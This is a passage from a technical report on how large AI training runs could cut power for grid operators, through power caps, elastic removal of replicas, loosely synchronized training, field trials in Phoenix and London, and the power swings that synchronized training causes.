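The cap loses less than half as much training as a three-hour hold, even on a cluster that already runs at a low power limit. If the accelerators start from full power, the cap also wastes little energy. The capped site uses 225 MWh in three hours and trains 26 percent more slowly, so it completes as much training as it would in 2 hours and 14 minutes at full power, which would use 223 MWh. The hold uses 120 MWh and completes no training.

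Suppose the grid operator asks for a cut of 60 MW instead of 25 MW. That leaves 10 MW for the accelerators, or 143 W each, which is their idle draw in this example. A PFI of 1.27 would imply that the run keeps about a third of its speed, which is impossible on idle power. The index is an average over caps that go no lower than 29 percent of the H200's rated power, so it does not apply to a cut this deep.

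The 200 W cap, the lowest NVIDIA allows on a B200, would save at most 56 MW, and only if the chip could stay within it while training. The H200 measurements suggest a more realistic maximum saving of 50 MW at that chip's lowest cap, with the run keeping 26 percent of its speed.

Even if the grid operator asked the site to cut its draw to 50 MW, a cap would be better than a hold. The site draws 40 MW during a hold, so three hours under the cap would use 30 MWh more. In that time the run would complete as much training as in 47 minutes at full power, which would use 78 MWh.

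The operator has to stop the run to save the full 60 MW. Holding the run in memory saves just enough power at the example's assumed idle draw. At the idle draw that Vadari measured on a B200, it saves 3 to 6 MW too little, so the operator would also have to switch off some of the machines.

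## Removing workers from a run while it continues

A power cap slows every accelerator in a run. An operator can instead remove some accelerators and let the rest continue at full speed, which engineers call elastic resizing. The operator could also shrink the run by saving a checkpoint, stopping, and restarting on fewer machines, but all the accelerators would then sit idle through two restarts, one to shrink the run and one to enlarge it again. In the 100 MW example, the two restarts would take at least 20 minutes. Elastic resizing avoids most of that idle time because the remaining processes keep running, with their state in memory.

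Engineers built these systems to survive hardware failures and to use cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back with about two minutes' notice. The curtailment in the example is an easier case, since the operator has 15 minutes and can choose which machines to remove.

### The smallest removable unit

A replica is a group of accelerators that shares one copy of the model. If one accelerator leaves, the software has to drop the whole replica or reorganize the run so that others take over its part.

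Dropping a replica is simple, but it removes many accelerators at once. *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 530-billion-parameter model in which one failed server takes 280 accelerators offline. Losing that replica, one of nine, slows training by about 11 percent. For a one-trillion-parameter model, the paper puts the slowdown at 17 percent.

Removing a whole replica is wasteful when only one server has failed, but a large curtailment means removing thousands of accelerators anyway. The operator still has to round up to whole replicas. In a run with 12 replicas, each is 8.3 percent of the workers, so an operator who wants to remove 10 percent has to remove 16.7 percent. Smaller replicas would allow finer steps, but each would have to fit the full training state into the memory of fewer chips. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas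 as a compromise, and freed accelerator memory by moving optimizer state into host memory.

### Dropping whole replicas

TorchFT, an extension of PyTorch, treats each replica as a separate job. The replicas average their gradients at every step, and the software uses regular signals from the machines to decide which replicas take part. If a replica disappears partway through a step, the others discard that step and continue without the missing replica. When it returns, it copies the current model from a healthy replica.

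PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a stress test that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 L40S accelerators, divided into 30 replicas. With a simulated failure every 60 seconds, training efficiency was 81 percent over 19 hours, because each failure wasted about one 11-second step. With a failure every 15 seconds, efficiency fell to 13 percent, though the model kept improving. An operator who removes a replica between steps would not lose a step. The test used no checkpoints, which is safe only while at least one replica keeps its power.

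Meta has tested the same approach on about 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. When Salpekar and colleagues killed one replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes. The software took 60 seconds to detect that the replica was gone and about 20 to repeat the interrupted step. A bug and a system that prevents abrupt changes in power each added 45 seconds. The team has since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power system's delay, so it expects a stall of about a minute and a half. A planned removal would not need the 60-second wait either. After the stall, each remaining accelerator worked as fast as before.

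A returning replica has to catch up with a model that changes every 20 seconds. It copies the latest state from the other replicas while they compute the next step, then contributes a gradient of zero to that step. Because it starts from the same state and receives the same combined update as the others, it ends the step with the same model. Rejoining stalled the run for about 100 seconds, partly because the first step on restarted machines is slow.

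At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues expect, a run would spend 44 percent of its time training if each failure required a ten-minute full restart. The figure would be 80 percent if each failure instead caused a three-minute stall followed by seven minutes of training on 11 replicas.

### Changing the layout during the run

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveR*, describe a system that can also change how the software splits the model. The run can then fit a number of accelerators that is not a multiple of the old replica size. The system works as follows:

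1. A controller receives notice of the change and sets the new layout: how many accelerators share each layer, how many pipeline stages there are, and how many replicas.
2. While the old layout keeps training, background threads open the connections for the new one. Any added machines start up in isolation. The software answers their communication calls locally, so the running machines never wait for them.
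3. A planner compares the two layouts and lists which slice of each layer has to move where. If four accelerators share a layer now and eight will share it next, each current slice is cut in half for two new owners.
4. At the end of a step, training pauses. The accelerators send the slices directly to one another, one layer at a time, through a buffer of at most 1 GB. No chip needs room for a second copy of the model.
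5. The software switches to the new connections in less than half a second, and the next step begins.

On 32 A800 accelerators, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, the pause lasted 2 to 6 seconds. A restart from a checkpoint took 14 to 23 times as long. Preparing the new layout took less than a minute and changed the length of a training step by 0.28 percent. In a 24-hour test with 47 resizes, the pauses totaled seven minutes, or about 9 seconds each, somewhat longer than the 2 to 6 seconds measured separately. Liu and colleagues also simulated a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 accelerators and projected a pause of 11 seconds after 90 to 150 seconds of preparation.

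All the accelerators must stay powered until the state transfer is complete, or the run falls back to its last checkpoint. Fifteen minutes' notice is more than enough time for the transfer. If the operator removes only whole replicas, hardly any state has to move, because the remaining replicas already hold it. Most of the transfer machinery is therefore useful only when the operator removes part of a replica.

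### Sharing out the work of missing machines

ReCycle keeps a replica running after one of its accelerators fails. Accelerators that hold the same layers in different replicas are interchangeable, so the software can send the failed accelerator's data to its counterparts without moving any parameters. The counterparts process the data during idle moments in their own pipelines. Many of those moments come at the wrong time, so Gandhi and colleagues split the backward pass into two parts and postpone one of them.

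Idle time can make up for the loss of only a small share of a run's workers. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a Llama 3 run on 8,192 accelerators had enough idle time to cover 30 simultaneous failures. If each failure removes the eight accelerators that share a pipeline stage, 30 failures remove 240 accelerators, or about 3 percent of the run.

The system in *ELASWAVE* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rebalances the whole run instead. It pauses at the end of a step and repairs the communication groups in place by removing the missing accelerator, connecting its neighbors and leaving the other links open. The repair took 0.15 to 0.37 seconds on 8 to 64 accelerators, compared with 12 to 16 seconds for rebuilding every group. If the missing accelerator held a unique slice of the optimizer state, a neighbor supplies a backup from host memory. Updating those backups at every step slows training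 by less than 1 percent.

When an accelerator leaves the run, the others that hold the same layers divide up its data. If three accelerators each processed two samples at a time, the remaining two now process three each. The extra work would make their pipeline stage the slowest in the run, so the system moves some of its layers to other stages. Training continues during the move. Until a layer's parameters reach the new stage, the old stage computes the layer's gradients and sends them to the new one.

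Moving whole layers rarely balances the stages exactly. ElasWave removes the remaining difference by raising the clock of the slowest stage from 1,400 MHz to at most 1,650 MHz. During a curtailment, the higher clock would use some of the power saved. An operator could instead lower the clocks of the other stages slightly, which should barely slow the run because those stages would otherwise be waiting for the slowest one.

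Some training methods switch off random parts of the model for each sample, and moving a sample to another accelerator would normally change which parts are switched off. To keep them the same, ElasWave moves the state of the random-number generators along with the data and layers.

Kang and colleagues compared ElasWave, ReCycle and TorchFT on 96 Huawei Ascend 910B accelerators. After one eight-accelerator server left a run with a 34-billion-parameter model, ElasWave trained 1.35 times as fast as ReCycle and 1.60 times as fast as TorchFT. TorchFT had to drop a replica of 32 accelerators and kept 64, while ElasWave kept 88. Having more accelerators would make ElasWave only 1.375 times as fast, so TorchFT must also have used its remaining accelerators less efficiently in this test. ReCycle ran out of memory when three servers left.

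None of the three systems had an advantage when the missing accelerators made up whole replicas. An operator who can choose which machines to remove will usually choose whole replicas, so the simplest method is good enough for most curtailments.

| System | What can leave | Pause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchFT | whole replicas | about one 11 s step per failure | 300 L40S |
| Meta's system | whole replicas | 3 min to leave, 100 s to rejoin | 98,000 H100 |
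| ReCycle | single servers | no parameters to move | 96 Ascend 910B, in Kang and colleagues' comparison |
| LiveR | any number that fits a new layout | 2–6 s | 32 A800 |
| ElasWave | single servers | under 0.4 s to repair communication, plus any wait for layers | 96 Ascend 910B |

### What a smaller run does to learning

The global batch is all the data that goes into one update of the model. When workers leave, the software can either let the batch shrink or keep it the same size by giving the remaining workers more data to process.

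ElasWave and ReCycle keep the number of samples averaged in each update the same, so the result differs from that of an undisturbed run only through rounding and random numbers. But with 7 of 12 replicas left, each has 12/7 as much work, so a step takes about 71 percent longer. In a small fine-tuning job that Kang and colleagues shrank from eight accelerators to seven, the training error differed from that of an undisturbed run by 0.2 percent on average, and by 0.045 percent when the random numbers matched.

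TorchFT and Meta's system let the batch shrink. Steps take as long as before, but each gradient averages fewer samples and is therefore noisier. With the simple update rule, if the gradient from one sample has a standard deviation of σ, the random part of an update has a typical size of

$$\eta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}$$

where η is again the size of the adjustment (the learning rate) and *B* is the number of samples in the batch. If *B* falls to 7/12 of its former size, the noise grows by 31 percent. Multiplying η by √(7/12), or 0.76, brings it back to its old level.

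Salpekar and colleagues tested this square-root rule on 256 H100s by training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. In their harshest setting, three replicas at a time were missing for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. Training fluctuated more for a while, and the rule reduced the fluctuations. The final training error and the scores on four separate test sets did not differ noticeably from those of an undisturbed run.

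The test was small, but it removed replicas for a much larger share of training than curtailment would. They were missing for 73 percent of the steps in each cycle, while fifty three-hour curtailments would affect 1.7 percent of a year's training. Removing almost all the replicas is riskier. The training error spiked when only one of the 30 remained, and PyTorch recommends setting a higher minimum.

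Because Meta's rule is that a run must use every batch exactly once, a replica that leaves the run and later returns resumes its own share of the data where it stopped. If the operator removed the same replicas in all fifty curtailments, they would fall 150 hours behind the others. To avoid this, the operator would have to rotate which replicas it removes or redistribute the data.

### Loosely synchronized training

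DiLoCo, a method from 2023, relaxes the lockstep itself. It divides the accelerators into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A learner trains alone for *H* steps before it exchanges results with the others. Its contribution is the difference between the model it started from and the one it has reached. A second optimizer then treats the average difference over *M* learners as a gradient:

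$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

All the learners continue from the updated model. The accelerators inside each learner still work in lockstep. The learners themselves communicate so rarely that they can be in different regions. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends the model in pieces to avoid peaks in network traffic. In both versions, a missing learner still holds up all the others at the next exchange.

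*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that removes that wait. Ordinary processors keep the shared model and collect updates from whichever learners are available, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that was briefly away resumes with slightly outdated parameters and receives the updates it missed. After a longer absence, a learner copies the state from another learner while the rest keep training.

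*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) lists other successors, including NoLoCo and SparseLoCo, which reduce traffic, waiting or sensitivity to failures. In the paper's own version, a scheduler can allow or hold back each exchange to protect users' requests on the same machines.

The loss in model quality appears small. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model both with ordinary data parallelism and with eight learners, and reported average scores on text and image tests.

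| Training data | Text, ordinary | Text, eight learners | Images, ordinary | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

With equal amounts of data, the loosely synchronized model was slightly worse than the ordinary model after short training and slightly better after long training, though these differences may be noise. After post-training, two 5-billion-parameter models produced by the new method scored 35.4 and 28.7 on a mathematics test, while the ordinary model scored 23.8. On a knowledge test, the ordinary model was about 3 points ahead.

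Using more learners can lower model quality. With 16 learners and 26 billion tokens, the average image score was 33.6, well below the ordinary score of 38.2. Combining updates too soon also lowers quality. In a test with eight learners of different speeds, the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the system updated the model as soon as any one learner reported instead of waiting for all eight. Adding a short waiting period for the others brought the score back to 37.0.

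The largest model in the quality comparison had 9 billion parameters, so the evidence does not cover runs large enough to draw 100 MW. Douillard and colleagues also cite an independent test from 2025 in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, but they argue that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

In their test closest to a curtailment, Douillard and colleagues simulated a daily cycle of available computing power. Four learners trained all the time, and four more joined while the run did half of its work. If learners could join and leave without delay, the run would take 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 of the time four learners need alone. They report exactly 0.75, with no loss of quality. Ordinary data parallelism took 1.02, because the time spent adding distant machines and communicating with them canceled the gain.

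Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight in one data center. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than 10 times slower, though they call that comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth.

This makes it practical to shut down a whole site for a few hours. Suppose the 100 MW site is one of eight equal sites that train one model. If that site pauses for three hours, the other seven continue and the run slows by one eighth, which sets it back by 22.5 minutes of full-speed training. In an ordinary synchronized run, all eight sites would wait for three hours unless the software could drop the paused site's replicas. The paused site loses three hours of its own computing either way.

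### Removing workers from the 100 MW run

Assume the run in the example has 12 equal replicas of about 5,800 accelerators each. The number of replicas that must be removed to cut 25 MW depends heavily on what happens to the removed machines.

To save 25 MW, the operator has to remove 42 percent of the workers (25/60) if the removed machines stay idle, because idling all of them would save 60 MW. If the operator switches the machines off, along with their share of the network, storage and cooling, removing all of them would save 100 MW, so removing 25 percent is enough.

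| Machines that leave | Workers needed for 25 MW | Whole replicas | Training lost over three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 42% | 5 of 12 | 75 min |
| Accelerators off, everything else on | 36% | 5 of 12 | 75 min |
| Off, with their share of other equipment | 25% | 3 of 12 | 45 min |

The last row is a best case because storage and the network between racks have to keep serving the rest of the run. At Meta's site, accelerators, CPUs and the switches inside racks account for 73 percent of the computing equipment's power budget, or up to 83 percent with network cards, conversion losses and smaller items. At those shares, switching off four replicas would save 24 to 28 MW and lose an hour of training.

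Leaving and rejoining adds between two and five minutes, based on Meta's measurements. Machines that were off also have to boot and restart their processes. If a quarter of the run returns 10 minutes late, the run loses another two and a half minutes. In the best case, removing machines therefore loses 50 minutes or slightly more, about the same as the 51 minutes lost under a power cap at the median PFI for dense models. If the removed machines only idle, a cap is clearly better.

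The comparison changes if the accelerators already run at a low power limit. A further cap then delays the run by about 79 minutes, while removing workers still delays it by 45 to 75 minutes, plus the time lost to interruptions.

Operators can remove replicas one at a time to spread the power reduction over the 15 minutes' notice. Each removal lowers demand by 5 MW if the replica idles, or by up to 8.3 MW if it switches off. But each removal may also briefly stall all the remaining replicas, making demand fall much further than intended until training resumes. Removing several replicas together causes only one such dip.

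Removing workers is most useful for deep power cuts, provided the removed machines can be switched off. To save 50 MW, the operator could in the best case turn off half the replicas and keep half the training speed, whereas the lowest practical power cap would keep about 26 percent. If the removed machines idled instead, the operator would have to remove 10 of the 12 replicas and would keep only 17 percent of the speed.

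## Field trials of power reduction on AI clusters

The estimates for the 100 MW run come from benchmarks and tests of single jobs, whereas field trials check whether a whole cluster can follow a grid operator's orders. In the two best-documented trials, in Phoenix in May 2025 and London in December 2025, the clusters met every power target. But both clusters were small and ran many jobs at once. No published trial seems to have covered a synchronized run that fills its site.

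### Phoenix, May 2025

The Phoenix cluster had 256 A100 accelerators in a commercial Oracle data center. At 400 W each, they could draw about 102 kilowatts (kW), a thousandth of the power in the 100 MW example. Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25 percent over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours of peak demand, and then restore power over 15 minutes without overshooting. According to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, peak events like these come with 24 hours' notice.

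Emerald AI's control software, Conductor, decided which jobs to slow or stop. Each job was labeled with how much of its average speed it could lose. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* lists four mixes of jobs, and the last column of the table shows one that is 80 percent training.

| Class | Permitted loss of speed | Kinds of job, all mixes | Accelerators in one mix |
|---|---|---|---|
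| Flex 0 | none | inference | 48 |
| Flex 1 | 10% | inference | 0 |
| Flex 2 | 25% | fine-tuning, inference | 48 |
| Flex 3 | 50% | pretraining, fine-tuning, inference | 160 |

Conductor left the Flex 0 jobs alone, and no other job lost more than its class allowed.

Conductor used different controls in the two main events. On May 1, when demand peaked at the utility Arizona Public Service, it paused some jobs and gave others fewer accelerators, without using power caps. On May 3, when demand peaked at Salt River Project, it combined caps with pauses and slowed each job according to what it could tolerate. The team also replayed a Californian emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15 percent and then by another 10 percent. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the team met every target. Using only caps preserved the most speed on average, while pausing the most flexible jobs before others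 affected the fewest jobs.

The permitted losses were generous, however. They applied to a job's average speed over three to six hours. When the average covered six hours, a Flex 3 job could stop for the whole three-hour event and still pass. If every job had lost as much as its class allowed, the cluster would have lost between 25 and 38 percent of its total speed, depending on the mix of jobs.

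The 25 percent cut also seems to refer to the accelerators' power rather than the whole building's. The team measured accelerator power with NVIDIA's monitoring software, and Latitude Media reports that the team had no access to the cooling system or backup power. In the 100 MW example, cutting accelerator power by 25 percent would save only 17.5 MW.

### London, December 2025

The London trial tested faster responses and orders without notice. The primary account is *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and the cloud company Nebius. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent orders to cut power use by up to 40 percent. The orders went to Nebius' 130 kW cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as operating under production conditions, but EPRI notes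 that it was out of active production during the tests.

Published accounts differ on the number of events. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* gives more than 200 simulated grid events, and NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* repeats that count. The primary report gives 22 dispatch events and more than 200 power targets. Williams and colleagues give 200 events in their paper's introduction and 22 in its description of the experiment. There were probably 22 events, some with many targets. One test, for example, followed a carbon signal that changed every five minutes, which would produce 12 targets an hour.

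The response times in the announcements are also slightly shorter than those in the primary report. In that report, the cluster cut power by 30 percent in under 40 seconds after a surprise order modeled on a 2019 British power failure, and took roughly a minute to meet a separate surprise order for a 40 percent cut. National Grid gives roughly 30 seconds for the first cut, and NVIDIA gives under a minute for the second. In a session with four unannounced orders within ten hours, the two immediate cuts took about 30 and 70 seconds. Rack meters reported only every 20 seconds or every minute, so these times depend on faster readings from the accelerators and a model that estimated the rest of the rack's power.

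Other orders lasted from two to ten hours. In a ten-hour test with a 10 percent power cut, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal speed. That figure is a poor measure of the slowdown across the whole cluster, because Conductor protects those jobs by taking power from lower-priority ones.

Most or all of the jobs fine-tuned models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Dozens of jobs shared the 96 accelerators, so the average job can have had only a few. Some jobs started and finished several times an hour, and Conductor did not have the schedule in advance.

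### Larger projects and operators' own data

NVIDIA lists five demonstrations of Conductor, in Phoenix, Chicago, Virginia, Portland and London. Williams and colleagues describe one that linked two 60 kW clusters, each with 80 H100s. When Conductor capped the accelerators in Virginia at 375 W for three hours, 10 percent of the users' requests moved to Chicago. The average wait for the first piece of an answer in Virginia rose by about 30 milliseconds. Inference can be shifted this way because each request is small and either site can answer it, but a synchronized training run has no separate requests to redirect.

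The largest completed test used a 70 MW data-center testbed and did not involve training. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes how Verrus, a data-center company, worked with the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies to demonstrate fast power cuts and temporary separation from the grid. The flexibility came from computing equipment other than GPUs.

The most relevant test still to come is at Aurora, an NVIDIA site in Virginia. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the 96 MW site would open later in the year if a series of pilots succeeded. EPRI planned flexibility tests there for late 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December. EPRI has announced six more demonstrations in the United States and Europe, and the City of Santa Clara has announced a pilot with Emerald AI and NVIDIA.

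Developers of the largest models have made promises but published little data. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to reduce power use during grid emergencies at US campuses it develops directly. OpenAI is testing the program in Georgia, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. Meta's Dimmer test remains the closest thing to a published result from an operator of very large runs, but it covered only one power panel and did not reduce power to large jobs.

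*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* uses 185 days of records from 155,410 Alibaba accelerators to estimate how much work a real fleet could stop. The records include no power measurements, so the study estimates power from how heavily jobs used the chips. On average, the fleet drew about 55.8 MW, and stopping all low-priority jobs while leaving their accelerators idling would have saved 3.55 MW, or 6.35 percent. For 95 percent of the time, the fleet could have saved at least 2.51 MW for one hour or 1.95 MW for a full day.

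These savings are far below the 25 to 40 percent in the trials, but they are not an upper limit, because the estimate leaves out power caps and assumes that high-priority training continues. If the operator also stopped high-priority training and offline inference, which has no users waiting, and their power fell by the same share, the total saving would be about 17 percent of the fleet's power. To cut more, the operator would have to slow or stop users' requests, switch machines off or reduce other equipment's power. The trial clusters had a more flexible mix of jobs, partly because the teams chose the jobs and their labels.

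### From many small jobs to one large run

Applying the trial results to frontier training, meaning the largest runs at the leading developers, requires several further assumptions. The weakest is that some jobs can stop while others continue. If a paused A100 still draws a fifth of its working power, Conductor could cut the Phoenix cluster's accelerator power by 25 percent by pausing 80 accelerators and leaving 176 at full speed. In the workload mix with 80 percent training, Flex 3 jobs occupied 160 accelerators, twice as many as Conductor would need to pause.

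A site with one synchronized run has only one job to slow, so that job's tolerance for slowdown determines how much power the site can save. The table applies the Phoenix classes to the 100 MW example, using the speeds measured on H200s training Llama 3 8B under different power caps. It assumes the accelerators start from full power and the permitted loss applies during the event itself.

| Class of the whole run | Permitted loss of speed | Saving with an even cap |
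|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | none | 0 MW |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 13 MW |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 25 MW |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 37 MW |

The run can therefore meet the 25 MW request only if its developer accepts a slowdown of about a quarter. Capping a single run can still lose less computing than pausing part of a mixed cluster. In the Phoenix calculation, pausing 80 accelerators gives up 31 percent of the cluster's computing, while an even cap that saves the same accelerator power would slow the H200 run by about 15 percent. But the operator of a mixed cluster can pause work that nobody needs soon. The operator of a single run can choose some of the machines to idle by removing replicas, but that run still bears the whole loss.

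Another assumption is that jobs can be stopped and restarted with little overhead. The Phoenix team treated the overhead of checkpoints as negligible because grid events are rare and training jobs often last for days or weeks. That reasoning holds for a large run over a whole year, since even with the slow restart estimated for the 100 MW run, 50 curtailments would take up only 0.6 percent of the year. The trials are poor evidence of the lost time in a single event, because the largest job in Phoenix had 64 accelerators and did not face the delays of connecting tens of thousands of them. In London, jobs ended so often that Conductor could also save power by delaying the next one, which is not possible during a run that lasts for months.

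How much a power cap slows a job also depends on the type of job. The Phoenix trial included pretraining of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and those jobs lost more speed at medium power caps than fine-tuning or inference did. The London trial included fine-tuning of the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, the kind of job that tolerated caps best in Colangelo and colleagues' tests. The London mix of jobs was therefore probably easier to slow than a frontier pretraining run.

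It is also uncertain whether a whole site would save the same percentage of power as its accelerators or racks. According to the London report, a 100 MW site is more complex because power, airflow and cooling must be coordinated across thousands of accelerators. Short rises and falls in power partly cancel out in a cluster running dozens of unrelated jobs, but they happen together in a synchronized run, so a site can meet its power target on average while its demand swings above and below that target every few seconds.

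Speed of response should carry over fairly well to a synchronized training run. Meta's machines apply new caps in less than a second, and the London software needed 40 seconds or more only for its largest or slowest cuts. A single long run also has a more predictable average power draw than a queue of jobs that start and stop at random. Before the trial, the Phoenix team measured how each job responded to power limits, and a developer could do the same for a run that will last for months.

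Full shutdowns remain largely untested. According to Latitude Media, some grid planners wanted more field data on data centers going entirely offline. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's program, said this would require flexibility in computing, cooling and backup power together. The Phoenix and London trials cut power by no more than 40 percent, so they provide no evidence about switching off a run's machines and restarting them all.

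### The partners' case and their interests

The trial partners (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius) argue that the same control software can scale from kilowatts to megawatts, with cooling limits factored into its decisions. Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's chief executive, also said in National Grid's announcement that the approach would apply to much larger sites.

They also argue that AI sites usually run a mixture of work. In NVIDIA's account of the Phoenix trial, Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at Databricks, whose software managed the cluster, said that often only a small percentage of jobs cannot be interrupted. This is a good argument for a cloud provider with many customers, but it does not answer the objection about a site built for one run. Colangelo and colleagues' measurements answer that objection better because they show that a single job can slow down under a power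 cap, although the tests used no more than 32 accelerators.

Emerald AI sells Conductor, and its employees wrote much of the published evidence. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August at a valuation of $1.05 billion. NVIDIA and National Grid's venture arm are investors. NVIDIA also benefits if new sites get power sooner, because those sites buy its accelerators. In September, *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) announced an alliance of 18 members from the AI and energy industries.

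These interests give little reason to doubt that the clusters hit their targets, because utilities set the terms in Phoenix, and in London EPRI and National Grid chose the size and timing of the orders, which Emerald AI did not know in advance. They give more reason to be cautious about the extrapolation to large sites, for which the partners have not yet published comparable measurements. EPRI itself calls the London trial a small-scale demonstration and describes the cluster as continuously dispatchable "at least for short periods of time."

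## Why training makes power demand swing within seconds

A synchronized run makes a site's power demand rise and fall every few seconds, even when nobody has asked the site to cut power. This happens because the chips work in lockstep. In *Balance of power*, Google engineers Gan and Ranganathan (2025) report swings of tens of megawatts on the company's training clusters, which can continue for weeks or months. Stopping a run abruptly produces the largest swing.

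### From one chip to the grid connection

A swing begins when an accelerator has no more calculations to run. During the forward and backward passes, its matrix units are busy almost all the time and the chip draws close to its rated power. It then waits for the other accelerators' gradients. Data still moves through its memory and network links, but the matrix units are idle, so power falls toward its idle level. Choukse and colleagues point out that power drops because calculations end, not because communication starts. Anything else that idles the matrix units therefore has the same effect.

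Chaudhary and colleagues compare their model with measurements of servers with eight H100s each, training a small language model. The servers drew about 82 percent of their rated power while computing and 25 percent during the dips, a fall of 70 percent. Power stayed above the idle level during the dips because some communication continued in the background.

In a hall full of unrelated jobs, one server's dip coincides with another's peak and the total hardly moves. In a synchronized run the dips coincide. Suppose each accelerator's power varies around its average with a standard deviation σ, and *K* of the *N* accelerators move together while the rest keep their own timing. The total then has a standard deviation of

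$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{K^2 + N - K}$$

If the power draw of each of *N* accelerators has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of their total draw is about σ√*N* when they vary independently and σ*N* when they vary in step. In the 100 MW example, 70,000 accelerators draw 1,000 W each at work and 143 W when idle. If each is idle for 0.56 seconds of a 3-second step, σ is about 334 W. The standard deviation of the total would then be 0.09 MW if the accelerators were independent and 23 MW if they all moved together. If 1 percent of them moved together and the rest stayed independent, it would be nearly three times the 0.09 MW figure.

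The power draw of accelerators in the same job rises and falls together, at least in small numbers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports that the combined power swing of 16 accelerators was 96 to 97 percent of the sum of their individual swings. Those figures come from software readings on the chips, averaged over a second, not from a meter on the building's supply.

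Power swings from separate training jobs on one site should partly cancel. The combined swing of eight equal runs would be about 2.8 times that of one run if their timing were unrelated, compared with eight times if they were synchronized. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines whether a shared power limit could synchronize such runs, which would eliminate this cancellation.

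### Four causes on different timescales

| Cause | How often | How long power stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at the end of a step | every second to every few tens of seconds | about 0.65 seconds in a rack trace |
| Checkpoint | every few minutes to half an hour | under a second to a few minutes |
| Start or planned stop | about once a day in Llama 3's training | minutes to hours |
| Crash or stall | about every three hours in Llama 3's training | until the run recovers, often ten minutes or more |

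The exchange at the end of each step causes by far the most swings. A run with 3-second steps produces almost 29,000 dips a day.

Checkpoint dips are rarer and can last much longer. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power drops steeply during a checkpoint and shoots up again tens of seconds later. Chaudhary and colleagues assume in their model that a write takes 30 seconds to three minutes and happens roughly every 20 minutes, with servers drawing 40 percent of their usual average power. Those figures suit writes that block training until they finish. If the software first copies the checkpoint to host memory and stalls training for a second or less, the dip is much like the one during an exchange between steps.

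Gan and Ranganathan also saw large swings in power demand when a job started, finished, halted or resumed. An operator can choose when most of these events happen and warn the utility.

A machine can crash without warning. The others then finish their current work and wait at the next exchange for data that never arrives, so the whole run's power demand falls within a step. *EasyRider* (2026) also attributes such dips to stalled exchanges, in which data stops flowing although no machine has crashed. Elastic training shortens the dips but does not remove them, because the remaining replicas still stall when one drops out.

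### Why a sudden pause is the largest swing

A pause begins like the data exchange at the end of any step, but the accelerators don't start computing again afterward. Their power then falls further because they also stop exchanging data. In the 100 MW example, accelerator power would fall by 49 MW at the end of a step, from 70 to 21 MW, if it dipped by the same 70 percent as in the measured servers. In a pause it falls by 60 MW, from 70 to 10 MW. The 49 MW figure is a high estimate because it assumes that every accelerator reaches its lowest power at the same moment.

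A pause also lasts long enough for cooling power to fall, whereas a half-second dip is over long before the cooling plant responds.

*EasyRider* puts the possible drop at 80 to 95 percent of a cluster's load within a fraction of a second. That range is realistic for the accelerators alone, since an H100 draws about 90 percent less power when idle than under a stress test, but it is probably too high for a whole site, where switches, storage and cooling keep running. According to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has warned of drops of 300 MW within moments as a training phase ends. A site that shed 60 percent of its demand, as in the example, would have to be drawing 500 MW beforehand to cause a drop that large.

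Resuming the run brings the same 60 MW back just as suddenly, unless the operator staggers the return.

### How a repeating pattern becomes a frequency

Grid engineers describe repeating power swings by frequency, because generators and power lines respond far more strongly to some frequencies than to others. Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), so a cycle that lasts *T* seconds has a frequency of 1/*T*. If a run computes for 20 seconds and then exchanges gradients for 2, the pattern repeats every 22 seconds, and its basic frequency is 1/22, or about 0.045 Hz.

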